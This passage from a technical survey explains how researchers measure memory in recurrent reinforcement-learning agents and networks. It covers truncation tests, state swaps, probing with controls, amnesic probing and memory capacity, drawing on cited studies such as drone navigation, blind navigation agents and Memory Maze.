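$$D_m = \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,\, o_{t-m+1:t}),\ \pi(\cdot \mid s',\, o_{t-m+1:t})\big)\big].$$

If $D_m$ is close to zero, the choice of action hardly depends on anything older than $m$ steps. The method would detect the latch's long memory, because two states of opposite sign still lead to opposite turns after any number of small inputs. A large $D_m$ is harder to interpret, since a borrowed state may be inconsistent with the observations that follow it.

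### When less history gives better results

*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* includes truncation tests with windows of 1 to 64 observations. The tests worked well on the copying tasks, where the correct lag is known. Copying from five steps back takes six observations, counting the present one, and copying from ten steps back takes eleven. All four network designs did best with a window of 8 on the first task and 16 on the second, which were the shortest tested windows that were long enough. The gradient scores of the same agents were much less accurate.

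Longer windows often lowered the score, though. On Copy-5, the GRU scored 1.000 with eight observations but averaged 0.348 over all seven windows. The windows of 16, 32 and 64 can therefore have averaged at most 0.48, even though each contained the observation to be copied. So the window with the best score is not necessarily the shortest one that is long enough. It would be better to report the whole curve, along with the intact agent's score.

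The paper's most striking figures come from a test of larger LEM networks. For each task, the researchers took the Temporal Range of a small network, added one, rounded up, and used the result as the window for a large network:

| Task | Unbroken memory | Full window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 0.474 | 0.953 (14 observations) | 0.637 (7) |
| Copy-3 | 0.934 | 0.970 (14) | 0.838 (7) |
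| Copy-10 | 0.561 | 0.979 (18) | 0.052 (9) |

The paper reports the first result as a "retention" of 201%, which is a misleading term because removing most of the agent's history doubled its score. As the paper concludes, the window was long enough, but the unbroken memory was apparently hurting the score. The half-window results show both effects of truncation. On Copy-10, nine observations cannot include the one from ten steps back, so the agent was bound to fail. On Copy-3, seven observations are more than enough, yet the score still fell.

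Irrelevant old observations may cause the harm by corrupting the policy through its recurrent state, a problem that Wang and colleagues call recurrent state contamination in their work on paired games. Rebuilding the state at every step would clear the traces of those observations. Scoring might also explain part of the difference, because the figures for unbroken memory are final training scores, and agents trained with PPO choose their actions partly at random during training.

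The oddest result is on Repeat First, where the agent has to remember the first observation. LEM did best there with a window of one, scoring 1.000. The scores seem to be relative to the best result on each task, because the highest score for every task in these truncation tests is exactly 1.000, including Copy-10, where no intact agent of this size had a return above 0.52. A score of 1.000 therefore doesn't mean that LEM solved the task. If the observation included the agent's previous action, LEM could also have copied that without any memory in the network. Either way, a best window of one wouldn't show how far back the intact agent looks.

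In ordinary CartPole, the LSTM did best with a single observation, and the GRU did equally well with every window. The LSTM's high Temporal Range on this task therefore seems to have reflected the influence of earlier observations that the agent did not need.

### Equal at the training length

Truncation tests usually cover episodes about as long as those used in training, and the results may not hold for longer ones. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents with several kinds of memory on tasks of up to 500 steps, then let them continue for 4,000. In one task, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, which stay in the same places. In another, MazeRunner, the agent has to reach three goals in a maze and restarts in the same maze after every attempt. The researchers also tried wiping the memory before each MazeRunner attempt.

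The table compares the four-vector summary with three alternatives. The full-history transformer keeps every step. Memo adds four new summary vectors after each segment and never overwrites the old ones. The scores are the number of doors opened or goals reached in 500 steps.

| Memory | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | Maze goals, last 500 | Same, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
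| Four-vector summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| Full-history transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 22.2 |

In the first 500 steps of Dark Key-to-Door, the researchers found no consistent difference between the four agents. By the end of the long run, the best agent was opening more than four times as many doors as the worst, a difference that a 500-step test would have missed.

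In the maze, both the full-history transformer and Memo almost stopped reaching goals, but for different reasons. Wiping Memo's memory restored it to 22.2 goals, a "retention" of about 1,200%, so what it carried over from earlier attempts must have caused its decline. Wiping the full-history transformer's memory did not help, so its accumulated history cannot fully explain its decline. The maze was a harsh test for all the agents because their training in it never included a second attempt.

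Memory can help and harm within the same episode. In another version of Dark Key-to-Door, the key and the door moved every 500 steps. The agent with the summary opened a door in 34% of the new layouts, compared with 72% for an agent trained without one, perhaps because it kept searching in the old places. But once it had found a door, it could return to it, so it averaged 9.4 doors per layout, compared with 1.9 for the other agent. A test that cleared the summary and recorded only the total would probably miss the harm at the start. Recording the effect separately for each part of an episode would show both the harm and the benefit.

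### A cue shown twice

Replacing observations one at a time can miss a memory completely if the agent received the same information more than once. Suppose the ten-step T-maze shows its sign at step 1 and again at step 3. The agent counts "up" as +1, "down" as −1 and a blank as 0, then adds the two values. It turns up if the sum is positive, turns down if it is negative, and guesses if it is 0.

| First sign | Second sign | Sum | Probability of turning up |
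|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 2 | 1 |
| blank | up | 1 | 1 |
| up | blank | 1 | 1 |
| blank | blank | 0 | 0.5 |
| down | up | 0 | 0.5 |
| down | down | −2 | 0 |

Blanking either sign alone has no effect, so each has a measured influence of zero, but blanking both forces the agent to guess. A truncation test avoids this error by removing everything before a certain point. The agent succeeds with a window of eight observations, which includes the second sign, and has to guess with seven. The test correctly shows that the agent needs nothing older than lag 7, but not that it also stored the sign from lag 9 and would have used it if the second sign had been missing.

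The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit between the two signs. It adds them in every order and averages what each contributes. Whichever sign comes first raises the chance of a correct turn from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each sign therefore gets 0.25, and together they account for the whole 0.5. The drawback is that $n$ observations have $2^n$ combinations. Even testing every pair in an episode of 400 steps would take 79,800 comparisons.

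A robot's camera usually captures the same cue in many frames. If the cube is in view for three seconds before the cup comes down, it appears in 30 frames at ten frames per second, and replacing one of them will probably change nothing. It makes more sense to remove the whole stretch in which the cube is visible.

Joint replacement can fail too, because changing two steps at once can hide the effect that each has on its own. In the maze with the flashing lamp, the agent turns up if the number of flashes is odd. Adding or removing one flash reverses the turn, but making such a change at two steps doesn't affect whether the number is odd, so the turn stays the same.

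### What to put in place of the past

The table above also shows that the influence of the first sign depends on what replaces it. The influence is zero with a blank and 0.5 with the opposite sign. It is 0.5 only because the agent now has two contradictory signs, which it may never have seen in training.

Zeros are the easiest replacement, but they often already mean something to the agent. A position of zero means the starting point to the blind navigation agents, and a black image may mean to a robot that someone has switched off the light. Random noise is unlikely to be mistaken for a real observation, but it has the drawback noted earlier for the paired games.

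A real alternative avoids both problems if it fits the rest of the history. The cups are an ideal case because a simulator can put the cube under a different cup and leave the shuffle unchanged, so every image after the cups come down is identical. Any change in the robot's later choice must then come from memory. This is much harder in a house, because moving a wall changes where the agent later bumps into things. Keeping the old collisions makes the history contradict itself, but updating them lets the agent learn about the wall from recent observations.

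Drawing the replacement at random understates influence, because the replacement sometimes matches the original. If nine signs in ten point up, the two match 82% of the time, so an agent that always follows the sign would have an average influence of 0.18 instead of 1. Counting only the replacements that differ from the original corrects this.

State swaps have the same weakness. With three cups, a randomly chosen donor episode has the cube in the same place a third of the time, so a robot that relied entirely on its state would still succeed in a third of swapped episodes. Checking whether the agent does what would have been right in the donor episode is more informative. Wang, Xue and colleagues did this in Dark Key-to-Door by giving agents the summary from a different room. On their next attempt, these agents were far more likely to go first to where the key had been in the donor's room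 than agents with their own summary or a cleared one. In CountRecall, the agents gave the donor's card counts until the next rewrite. Unfamiliar input might explain why an agent does badly after a swap, but it is very unlikely to make the agent go to the key's location in a room it had never visited.

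## Reading past observations from the internal state

When Wang, Xue and colleagues gave an agent the memory summary from another room, the agent went to where the key had been in that room, so the summary must have contained the key's location. Researchers can look for such contents without disturbing the agent by using a probe, a small separate model trained after the agent's own training ends to predict some quantity from the agent's internal activity. If a probe can predict an observation from 50 steps ago, the state still contains information about that observation. But the agent may never use that information, and it may depend heavily on old observations that no probe can recover.

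### One probe for each lag

The researcher runs the trained agent for many episodes with its weights fixed, and records the hidden state $h_t$ and the observation $o_t$ at every step. For each lag $k$, a linear probe then predicts the old observation from a weighted sum of the numbers in the state:

$$\hat o_{t-k} = W_k h_t + b_k.$$

Ridge regression, a common fitting method, picks the weights $W_k$ and the constant $b_k$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns. The score is the share of the variance that the probe explains in new episodes,

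$$R^2_k = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|o_{t-k} - \hat o_{t-k}\|^2}{\sum_t \|o_{t-k} - \bar o\|^2},$$

where $\bar o$ is the average observation. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For categories, such as the direction of a sign, researchers use accuracy instead. Plotting the score against $k$ gives a decoding curve (and adding up the scores over all lags gives the memory capacity).

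Each lag needs its own probe because a network may encode the same cue differently as the cue gets older. For example, *ALER* (2026) describes an agent with a writable memory, where a probe for the previous cue scored 0.52 when the researchers carried it over from episodes of other lengths and 0.98 when they refitted it at a length of 50. With the first probe alone, they would have concluded that the agent had lost most of the information.

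The test set must contain only episodes that were not used to fit the probe. If the researcher splits the recorded steps at random, the state at step 200 may end up in the fitting set and the almost identical state at step 201 in the test set. The problem is worse when a cue stays the same for a whole episode, because the probe can learn to identify the episode from something irrelevant, such as its starting position, and output the cue that goes with it.

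### Three controls

The first control predicts the past from the present observation alone. Suppose the agent observes a slowly changing temperature, with a correlation of 0.95 between one step and the next. The present reading then predicts the reading $k$ steps ago with a score of $0.95^{2k}$, which is 0.36 at lag 10 and 0.05 at lag 30. A network that kept only the newest reading would produce a smoothly falling curve that looks like a fading memory. Only the part of the score above this baseline is evidence of memory. The baseline probe should be nonlinear, since the agent's network can also compute nonlinear functions of the present observation. For language-model agents, the equivalent control compares the probe with predictions from the visible text, as *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) does.

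The second control applies the same procedure to an untrained network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that responded to social emotions. The paper warns that probing can similarly give plausible results for networks that have learned nothing. When probing for memory, however, an untrained network's high score may be accurate, because random recurrent weights can carry real traces of old inputs, but those traces cannot be attributed to training.

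For the third control, the researcher shuffles the targets and fits the probe again. A linear probe with 512 inputs and no penalty will explain about a quarter of the variance of noise in the 2,000 examples used to fit it, but none in new examples. If the probe scores clearly above chance on new data with shuffled targets, it means that information has leaked between the two sets. If the cue is constant within an episode, the researcher should shuffle it between whole episodes, because shuffling individual steps would destroy the pattern that lets the probe score well by identifying the episode.

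### A drone that may only know where it is

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) used linear ridge probes on an LSTM policy that steers a simulated drone past ten other aircraft. They fitted the probes on 250 flights and tested them on another 250. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's present position and 0.72 for its distance to the nearest aircraft. They scored 0.72 to 0.84 for the same quantities ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier. Conrad and colleagues describe this as a gradually fading memory trace.

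The present observation could explain the position scores equally well. It includes the distances to the edges of the flying area, a square with 20-metre sides, so it determines the drone's position. The drone covers 1.5 metres in ten steps. If its positions were spread evenly over the square and it flew straight, using its present position as the guess for its position ten steps earlier would score about 0.97. The same guess for 30 steps earlier would score 0.70. Both scores are higher than those for the LSTM's state, so the probes give no evidence that the state contains a record of earlier positions.

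The probes for the future support this interpretation. They predicted the distance to the nearest aircraft 30 steps ahead with a score of 0.69. No memory can contain a future observation, so this score must come from regularities in how the aircraft move. Flights that ended within those 30 steps may also have raised it. The same regularities let a probe infer past distances from the present, so decoding the future is an easy check on the past scores. If a probe decodes the future about as well as the past, the past scores probably depend little on memory.

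This drone does need memory, however. A policy without it succeeded in only about 10% of flights, even with three other aircraft. One reason is that the direction of the destination is visible for five steps and then hidden for 40. That direction would be a better target for a memory probe while it is hidden.

Conrad and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a human or a safety system briefly takes over the controls. After the policy regained control, probes could recover less information from its state, especially about the past. That could mean the information was gone or the network now encoded it differently, so the researchers also fitted new probes to the states after interruptions. They then compared interrupted flights with otherwise identical uninterrupted ones. The interruption turned a success into a failure in 39% of flights in the quarter that lost the least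 decodable information, and in 54% of flights in the quarter that lost the most.

Swapping internal states gives firmer evidence that the state itself matters. When the researchers replaced the state in an uninterrupted flight with the state from the matching interrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and observation unchanged, the collision rate rose by 4.6%.

### What the blind agents' memories contain

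Wijmans and colleagues used several probes on the agents that cross unfamiliar houses without seeing the walls, but only one was linear.

| Target | Probe | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the last move hit something | Linear | 98% correct | 50% for random guesses |
| Position up to 256 steps ago | Three-layer network | Larger errors for detours | Other parts of the path |
| Floor plan near the path | Network with convolutions | 32.5% overlap | 12.5% for an untrained agent |
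| The same journey again | A second navigation agent | 85.0% path efficiency | 62.9% for the first agent |

A linear probe detected collisions with 96% accuracy using only ten of the 3,072 numbers in the state. This probe covers only one step back, so it does not measure long memory.

The researchers trained a separate network for each lag to predict the agent's earlier position. The error was larger for detours, where the agent walked in a rough loop, and they conclude that the agents forget these. Part of the difference may come from the error measure, because they divided the error by the distance between the old position and the present one. A loop brings the agent back near its starting point, so this distance is smaller and the same error in metres counts for more. A second decoder, which marked all the places an agent had visited on a map, did not have this problem, and it was also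 less confident about a detour in the example they show.

These position probes also need a baseline that uses only the present observation. The agent's position readings are relative to where it started, so a decoder given only the present reading can guess that the agent was earlier somewhere between the start and its current position.

The floor-plan score is the area that the predicted and true maps share, divided by the area that either covers. The houses were new to both the agent and the decoder, but the decoder had already learned what houses look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The untrained agent's score of 12.5% is roughly what the decoder can achieve from this knowledge when the agent's memory is useless, so the rest of the trained agent's score depends on what that agent stored.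 The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, although these agents had more information. They suspect that these agents didn't need to build a map because their task was easier.

The last row is the memory transplant described earlier. The memory accounts for only 13 of the 22 points gained, and about three of the other nine arise because the second agents attempted only journeys that the first had completed. A memory from an untrained network led along the same path was no better than an empty one. A trained agent's memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. The second agents also took shortcuts through places the first had never entered, so the memory was more than a list of moves to replay.

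### Memory Maze and the choice of probe

Researchers sometimes reject linear probes, as Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2023) did in an older benchmark paper, *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. They introduced Memory Maze, in which an agent with a first-person view has to keep finding coloured objects in a maze that changes with each episode. Besides scoring agents, they trained recurrent networks on recorded journeys and tried to read the wall layout from the networks' states. A linear probe did poorly, partly because it had to combine the state with the agent's position to place the walls on a fixed map, so they used a probe with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

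| Percentage of the wall map correct | Small maze (9 × 9) | Large maze (15 × 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every maze | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Network without memory | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| Best recurrent network | 94.0 | 80.5 |
| Network trained to output the map | 99.7 | 88.5 |

In the large maze, the score of 80.5% closes only 8% of the gap between the two baselines, a network without memory and a perfect map. In the small maze, the best network closed 62% of the gap. The last row shows that a network of similar design could have stored much more.

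*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) later presented an agent that played the game better than earlier ones, beating the human score in all but the largest of the four mazes.

A probe this powerful might construct much of the map itself. Pasukonis and colleagues found that additional layers brought little gain, and that the same probe scored barely above 80.8% on an untrained network. These checks rule out a probe that can extract a map from any network. But the trained network could still contain unorganized memories of views that the probe assembles into a map, which the agent's own policy might be unable to do.

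Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's internal state. In their control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

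The control-task method assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the same probes read a network with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the task for every word in its training data.

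The first objection is serious for memory. Suppose an agent watches a deck of cards, and a probe predicts the suit of the card from 20 steps ago with 90% accuracy. For the control, each of the 52 cards gets one of four random labels, and a second probe predicts the label with 85% accuracy. The selectivity is only five points. But the second probe could only do this well if the state still distinguished most of the cards 20 steps later, so its success is evidence for memory. Shuffling labels between episodes is a safer control, because then no state can contain the answer.

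### A perfect record that nobody reads

Even an ideal decoding curve says nothing about use. Consider a chain of 101 units that pass their contents along:

$$u_0(t) = x_t, \qquad u_j(t) = u_{j-1}(t-1).$$

Unit $j$ always contains the input from $j$ steps ago. If the inputs are independent of each other, a linear probe scores 1 at every lag up to 100 and 0 after that. A probe trained at lag 20 would fail at lag 21, because the input has moved to the next unit. If the policy reads only the first unit, $u_0$, the action depends only on the present input, so the influence $I_k$ is zero at every lag from 1 onwards. Gradients of the action, truncation tests and state swaps would all show this.

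None of the three controls detects the problem, because they all test whether the internal state really contains a record of past observations, and it does. The present input contains no information about earlier inputs, shuffled targets give a score of zero, and a network that learned the chain in training would easily beat an untrained one.

### Odd or even

The opposite error is possible too. Let an agent receive a signal $x_t$ of 0 or 1 at each step, with equal probability, and let its state record only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even:

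$$s_t = (s_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2.$$

At the end, the agent turns up if the number is odd and down if it is even. Changing any one signal, however old, reverses the turn, so $I_k = 1$ at every lag.

If 0 and 1 are equally likely, even the best probe, linear or not, identifies each of those signals correctly only half the time, at every lag. With two signals, an odd count means that they were 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for longer sequences, because the other signals are as likely to add up to an odd number as to an even one. If ones are rare, whether the count is odd or even gives a little information about each signal. When each of ten signals has a 10% chance of being 1, the chance that a particular signal was 1 is 12.7% if the count is odd and 7.8% if it is even.

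The shell game has the same property. If the shuffle makes every final position equally likely, a robot that has followed the cube perfectly knows where the cube is now, but that position carries no information about where the cube started. A probe for the original cup would be right a third of the time, the same as if the robot had forgotten everything.

So the researcher has to probe for the right quantity, here the count itself. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) did this with GRU agents on a similar task. The agent sees a string of zeros and ones, chooses about half of them itself, and earns a reward if the final number of ones is even. A GRU trained directly to report the count did so perfectly, even on strings four times as long as those in training. But agents trained with A2C, a simple reinforcement-learning method, did no better than random play, and a linear probe for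 the count did no better than chance. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger method, reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, compared with 67% for random play, and the probe beat always guessing the most common value by 13 to 20 percentage points.

Allchin then generated 153 similar tasks at random. In 103 of them, no input could lead from two different states to the same one, so a difference made by an old input never disappears. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of these, compared with 20 of the other 50. Agents therefore tend to fail on the tasks where individual old inputs are hardest to decode. A flat decoding curve on such a task could mean either that the agent learned the state or that it didn't, and only a probe for the state itself can distinguish the two.

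### Keeping what predicts the future

The count and the cube's position are both simple belief states, which can replace the whole history when an agent predicts what comes next. If two histories lead to the same belief state, an ideal memory can discard the details that distinguish them, so a good memory may have a poor decoding curve.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave the models strings of 20,000 letters from artificial random processes, each with a few hidden states. If $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process emits letter $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the belief $\eta$, a row of probabilities for the hidden states, changes with each letter by

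$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{t-1}T^{(x_t)}}{\eta_{t-1}T^{(x_t)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers computed this belief exactly and trained linear probes to predict it from the models' activity. Over 40 processes, the best layer's score ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave scores that were extremely low.

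A model could also score well by representing only the next-letter probabilities, which depend on the belief. In one family of processes, these probabilities contain the same information as the belief, so no linear probe can separate the two. In two other families, the models' activity predicted the belief better than the next-letter probabilities could, so the activity must have contained information beyond those probabilities.

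A belief that formally depends on the entire text does not require a long memory in practice. In four examples, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were only about as accurate as those of a statistical model that uses the last 4 to 11 letters, although Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity contained enough information for better predictions.

Simple recurrent designs can also track hidden states. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear memory's error in identifying the hidden state falls to zero at the same rate as the ideal method's.

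### Erasing what the probe finds

To find out whether a network uses decodable information, researchers can erase it and watch the behaviour. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2021 as "amnesic probing". If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe reads, scaled to length 1, then replacing the state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

removes everything along that direction. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction as well, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing equally many random directions shows how much harm comes from the damage alone. Elazar and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe was a poor guide to how much a model relied on the information.

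In the unread chain, erasing an old input changes nothing, which is the correct result. But erasing an input that the agent does use may have only a delayed effect. Halfway along a T-maze corridor, an agent keeps walking toward the junction whatever the sign showed, so the researcher has to let the episode continue until the agent reaches the junction and has to guess which way to turn.

More recent tests replace the information instead of erasing it, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Balcells and colleagues changed the belief in the models' activity at the last ten letters. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the predictions towards those that fitted the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, the belief includes the next-letter probabilities, which alone might have caused the change.

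Allchin shifted the agents' activity along the direction that encoded the task's state. In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state, this produced the expected new action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts of the same size. Five agents without the extra training had to produce strings ending in 101. A linear probe could read the state well on this task, but the shift worked in 4% to 47% of cases, and in two agents it worked no better than a random shift. Those two may have ignored the information the probe found or used another copy of it that the shift left intact.

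## Memory capacity

A network's memory capacity is the sum of its decoding scores over all lags. Herbert Jaeger introduced the measure in 2002 for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay at their random initial values while training adjusts only a linear readout. The sum does not show how old the remembered information is, and in many networks it changes with the scale of the input.

To measure memory capacity, researchers feed the network a stream of independent random numbers $x_t$. The capacity at lag $k$, $C_k$, is the score $R^2_k$ of the best linear probe for the input from $k$ steps ago. The memory capacity is $C_0 + C_1 + C_2 + \dots$, though some researchers leave out $C_0$. Because the inputs are independent, the present input contains no information about earlier ones, so this measurement does not need the present-observation baseline that other probes need.

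The total cannot exceed the number of units, $N$. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, credit this bound to Jaeger. The $N$ numbers in the state can be recombined into at most $N$ uncorrelated numbers with variance 1, without changing what a linear probe can recover. $C_k$ is then the sum of the squared correlations between $x_{t-k}$ and each of these new numbers. Since the inputs are uncorrelated, each squared correlation is the share of a new number's variance that one input accounts for. These shares add up to at most 1 for each new number, so the total over all lags is at most $N$. The chain of 101 units from the previous section reaches this limit, with a capacity of 1 at every lag from 0 to 100.

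### The leaky integrator

A network with a single unit shows what the total leaves out. Let the unit keep a fraction $a$ of its content at each step and add the new input:

$$h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

If the inputs have variance 1, the state has variance $1/(1-a^2)$ and its covariance with the input from $k$ steps ago is $a^k$. The capacity at lag $k$ is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the state:

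$$C_k = a^{2k}(1-a^2).$$

These values add up to 1 for every $a$ between 0 and 1. The gradient at lag $k$ is $a^k$, so the average lag, weighted by the gradient, is $a/(1-a)$.

| $a$ | $C_0$ | $C_{10}$ | $C_{50}$ | Total capacity | Gradient-weighted average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0000007 | below $10^{-30}$ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.023 | 0.000005 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 1 | 99 |

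Total memory capacity is the same for a unit that mostly reflects its latest input and for one that averages over hundreds of steps. The capacities at individual lags distinguish the two, but applying a threshold to them can mislead. With a threshold of 0.05, the memory horizon is 6 steps for $a = 0.9$, while the unit with $a = 0.99$ seems not to remember even the present input. With a threshold of 0.01, the horizons are 13 and 34 steps. The slower unit contains a little information about each of many inputs, so no single input can be reconstructed well from it.

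### Linear networks almost always reach the maximum

The result for one unit extends to larger linear networks, $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + cx_t$. An input first moves the state along $c$, and its trace lies along $Ac$ one step later, $A^2c$ two steps later, and so on. The controllability matrix has the first $N$ of these vectors as its columns, and its rank is the number of linearly independent directions among them. Gonon and colleagues proved that the memory capacity equals this rank if the inputs are independent. As in the earlier argument, this is probably because the state of a linear network consists entirely of weighted past inputs, so the shares for each recombined number add up to exactly 1.

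The rank can be low in special cases. For example, if each unit keeps 0.9 of its own content and the units do not interact, every trace lies along $c$, and the capacity is 1 however many units there are. But if the weights come from a continuous random distribution, the rank is $N$ with probability 1. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) conclude in *Memory of recurrent networks* that searching for random linear networks with a higher capacity is pointless, since nearly all of them already have the maximum.

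Many researchers had nevertheless reported differences between such networks. Ballarin and colleagues attribute these to numerical errors, which can make estimates too high or too low. Estimates can be too low because the vectors $A^kc$ tend to become nearly parallel as $k$ grows, and limited numerical precision then makes some of their directions indistinguishable. They argue that Gallicchio's 2020 claim that sparse connections maximise memory rests mainly on an artefact of this kind.

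Short simulations produce estimates of memory capacity that are too high. Even if the state contains nothing about an old input, the state and the input will be slightly correlated by chance, and squaring makes every such correlation positive. For a standardised network run for $T$ steps, this adds about $N/(T-k)$ to the estimate at lag $k$. With 100 units and 1,000 steps, the error is about 0.1 at each short lag and adds up to 69 over lags 0 to 500. A network with a true capacity of 100 would then appear to have a capacity of about 169, well above the theoretical maximum. A run of 10,000 steps reduces the total error over the same lags to about 5.

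### Changing the capacity by rescaling the input

In nonlinear networks the total does vary, but Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025), in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks*, show that this doesn't make it more useful. Their networks follow

$$h_t = \varphi(Ah_{t-1} + cx_t),$$

where $\varphi$ leaves small numbers unchanged and turns any number beyond some size $D$ into 1 or −1. The input is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, and $A$ shrinks every vector.

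No unit's activity can exceed 1 in size, so with 30 units and a matrix that multiplies lengths by at most 0.95, the old state contributes at most 5.2 to any unit. If $\sigma$ is large enough that the new input contributes more than $5.2 + D$ to every unit, the input alone determines whether each unit ends up at 1 or −1. The network then has only two possible states, one for each value of the present input, so $C_0$ is 1 and the capacity at every other lag is 0.

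If $\sigma$ is small enough, every unit stays in the range where $\varphi$ leaves its input unchanged, so the network behaves exactly like a linear one and its capacity is almost certainly $N$. The same weights can therefore give the lowest or highest capacity depending on $\sigma$, and intermediate scales give values in between. In simulations with 30 units and three kinds of random matrix, the capacity always fell to 1 as the input grew.

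Ballarin and colleagues conclude that memory capacity has "no practical value" as a measure of what a network can do. This seems right for the total capacity, but the saturation argument requires the input to reach every unit directly. In a chain of tanh units where only the first receives the input, each unit takes one of two values depending on a single past input, so the capacity is $N$ at any scale. A closed input gate can similarly protect an LSTM cell from large inputs. The floor of 1 also requires the input to take only two values. If the inputs come from a normal distribution with a very large variance, the saturated state depends only on the sign of the present input, and the capacity falls to $2/\pi$, or 0.64.

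### Curves for a given agent and its own inputs

Ballarin and colleagues allow that memory capacity may offer some insight into how a given model handles a given input sequence. A researcher examining a trained agent is in this situation, because the weights are fixed and the task determines what the agent observes and at what scale. The curve of $C_k$ over lags then describes what can be decoded linearly from the agent's state in that task, and there is no need to sum it over lags. Independent random inputs would be a poor substitute for the task's observations, because they could push the network into states that never occur during the task.

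Real observations are usually correlated over time. Gonon and colleagues extended the definition to such inputs, and their bounds depend on the correlations as well as the number of units. In *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, Marzen (2017) derives formulas for the leaky integrator when the correlation between inputs $k$ steps apart is $e^{-0.1k}$. A unit with $a = 0$, which holds only the latest input, has a total capacity of 5.5, far above the limit of 1 for independent inputs, because the latest input resembles the earlier ones. A present-observation baseline is therefore necessary again when inputs are correlated.

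Marzen also defines predictive capacity, the same sum for future inputs, and the two can conflict. Her formulas give these values for the leaky integrator:

| $a$ | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 18.6 | 0.45 |

As $a$ approaches 1, memory capacity rises to 20 and predictive capacity falls to 0. For this input, the best linear forecast uses only the latest value, but a unit with $a$ close to 1 averages over many past values, so the latest one has little weight.

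For a second input, which mixes fast and slow fluctuations, some averaging helps and the best $a$ is about 0.8. At that value the predictive capacity is about 1.65, and no linear network of any size can exceed 1.652. Randomly chosen networks needed about five units to do as well. A good predictor may therefore have a low memory capacity, just as an agent that keeps only its belief state may have a poor decoding curve.

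### Noise and Fisher memory

The maximum capacity of linear networks also depends on reading the state perfectly. If two leaky integrators receive the same independent inputs, one with $a = 0.9$ and the other with $a = 0.89$, their contents are almost identical. Their total capacity is still exactly 2, because an ideal probe can use the difference between them. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 4% of the typical size of the state, the total drops to 1.39.

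Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, found a similar effect in random networks of 1,000 tanh units with noise. Capacity rose more and more slowly as they read out more units, because the units' activities were correlated. Pairs of units were only weakly correlated, but the combined effect was large.

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, studied noise that enters the network itself. In their model, every unit receives independent noise $\epsilon_t$ at every step:

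$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + cx_t + \epsilon_t.$$

What remains of an input after $k$ steps is $A^kc$. The noise also passes through $A$ and accumulates. If the noise has variance 1, its covariance in the state is $S = \sum_j A^j(A^j)^\top$. The Fisher memory at lag $k$ compares the two:

$$J_k = (A^kc)^\top S^{-1}(A^kc).$$

When $c$ has length 1, this is the signal-to-noise ratio in the state relative to that of the input. For the leaky integrator it equals $a^{2k}(1-a^2)$, the same curve as before.

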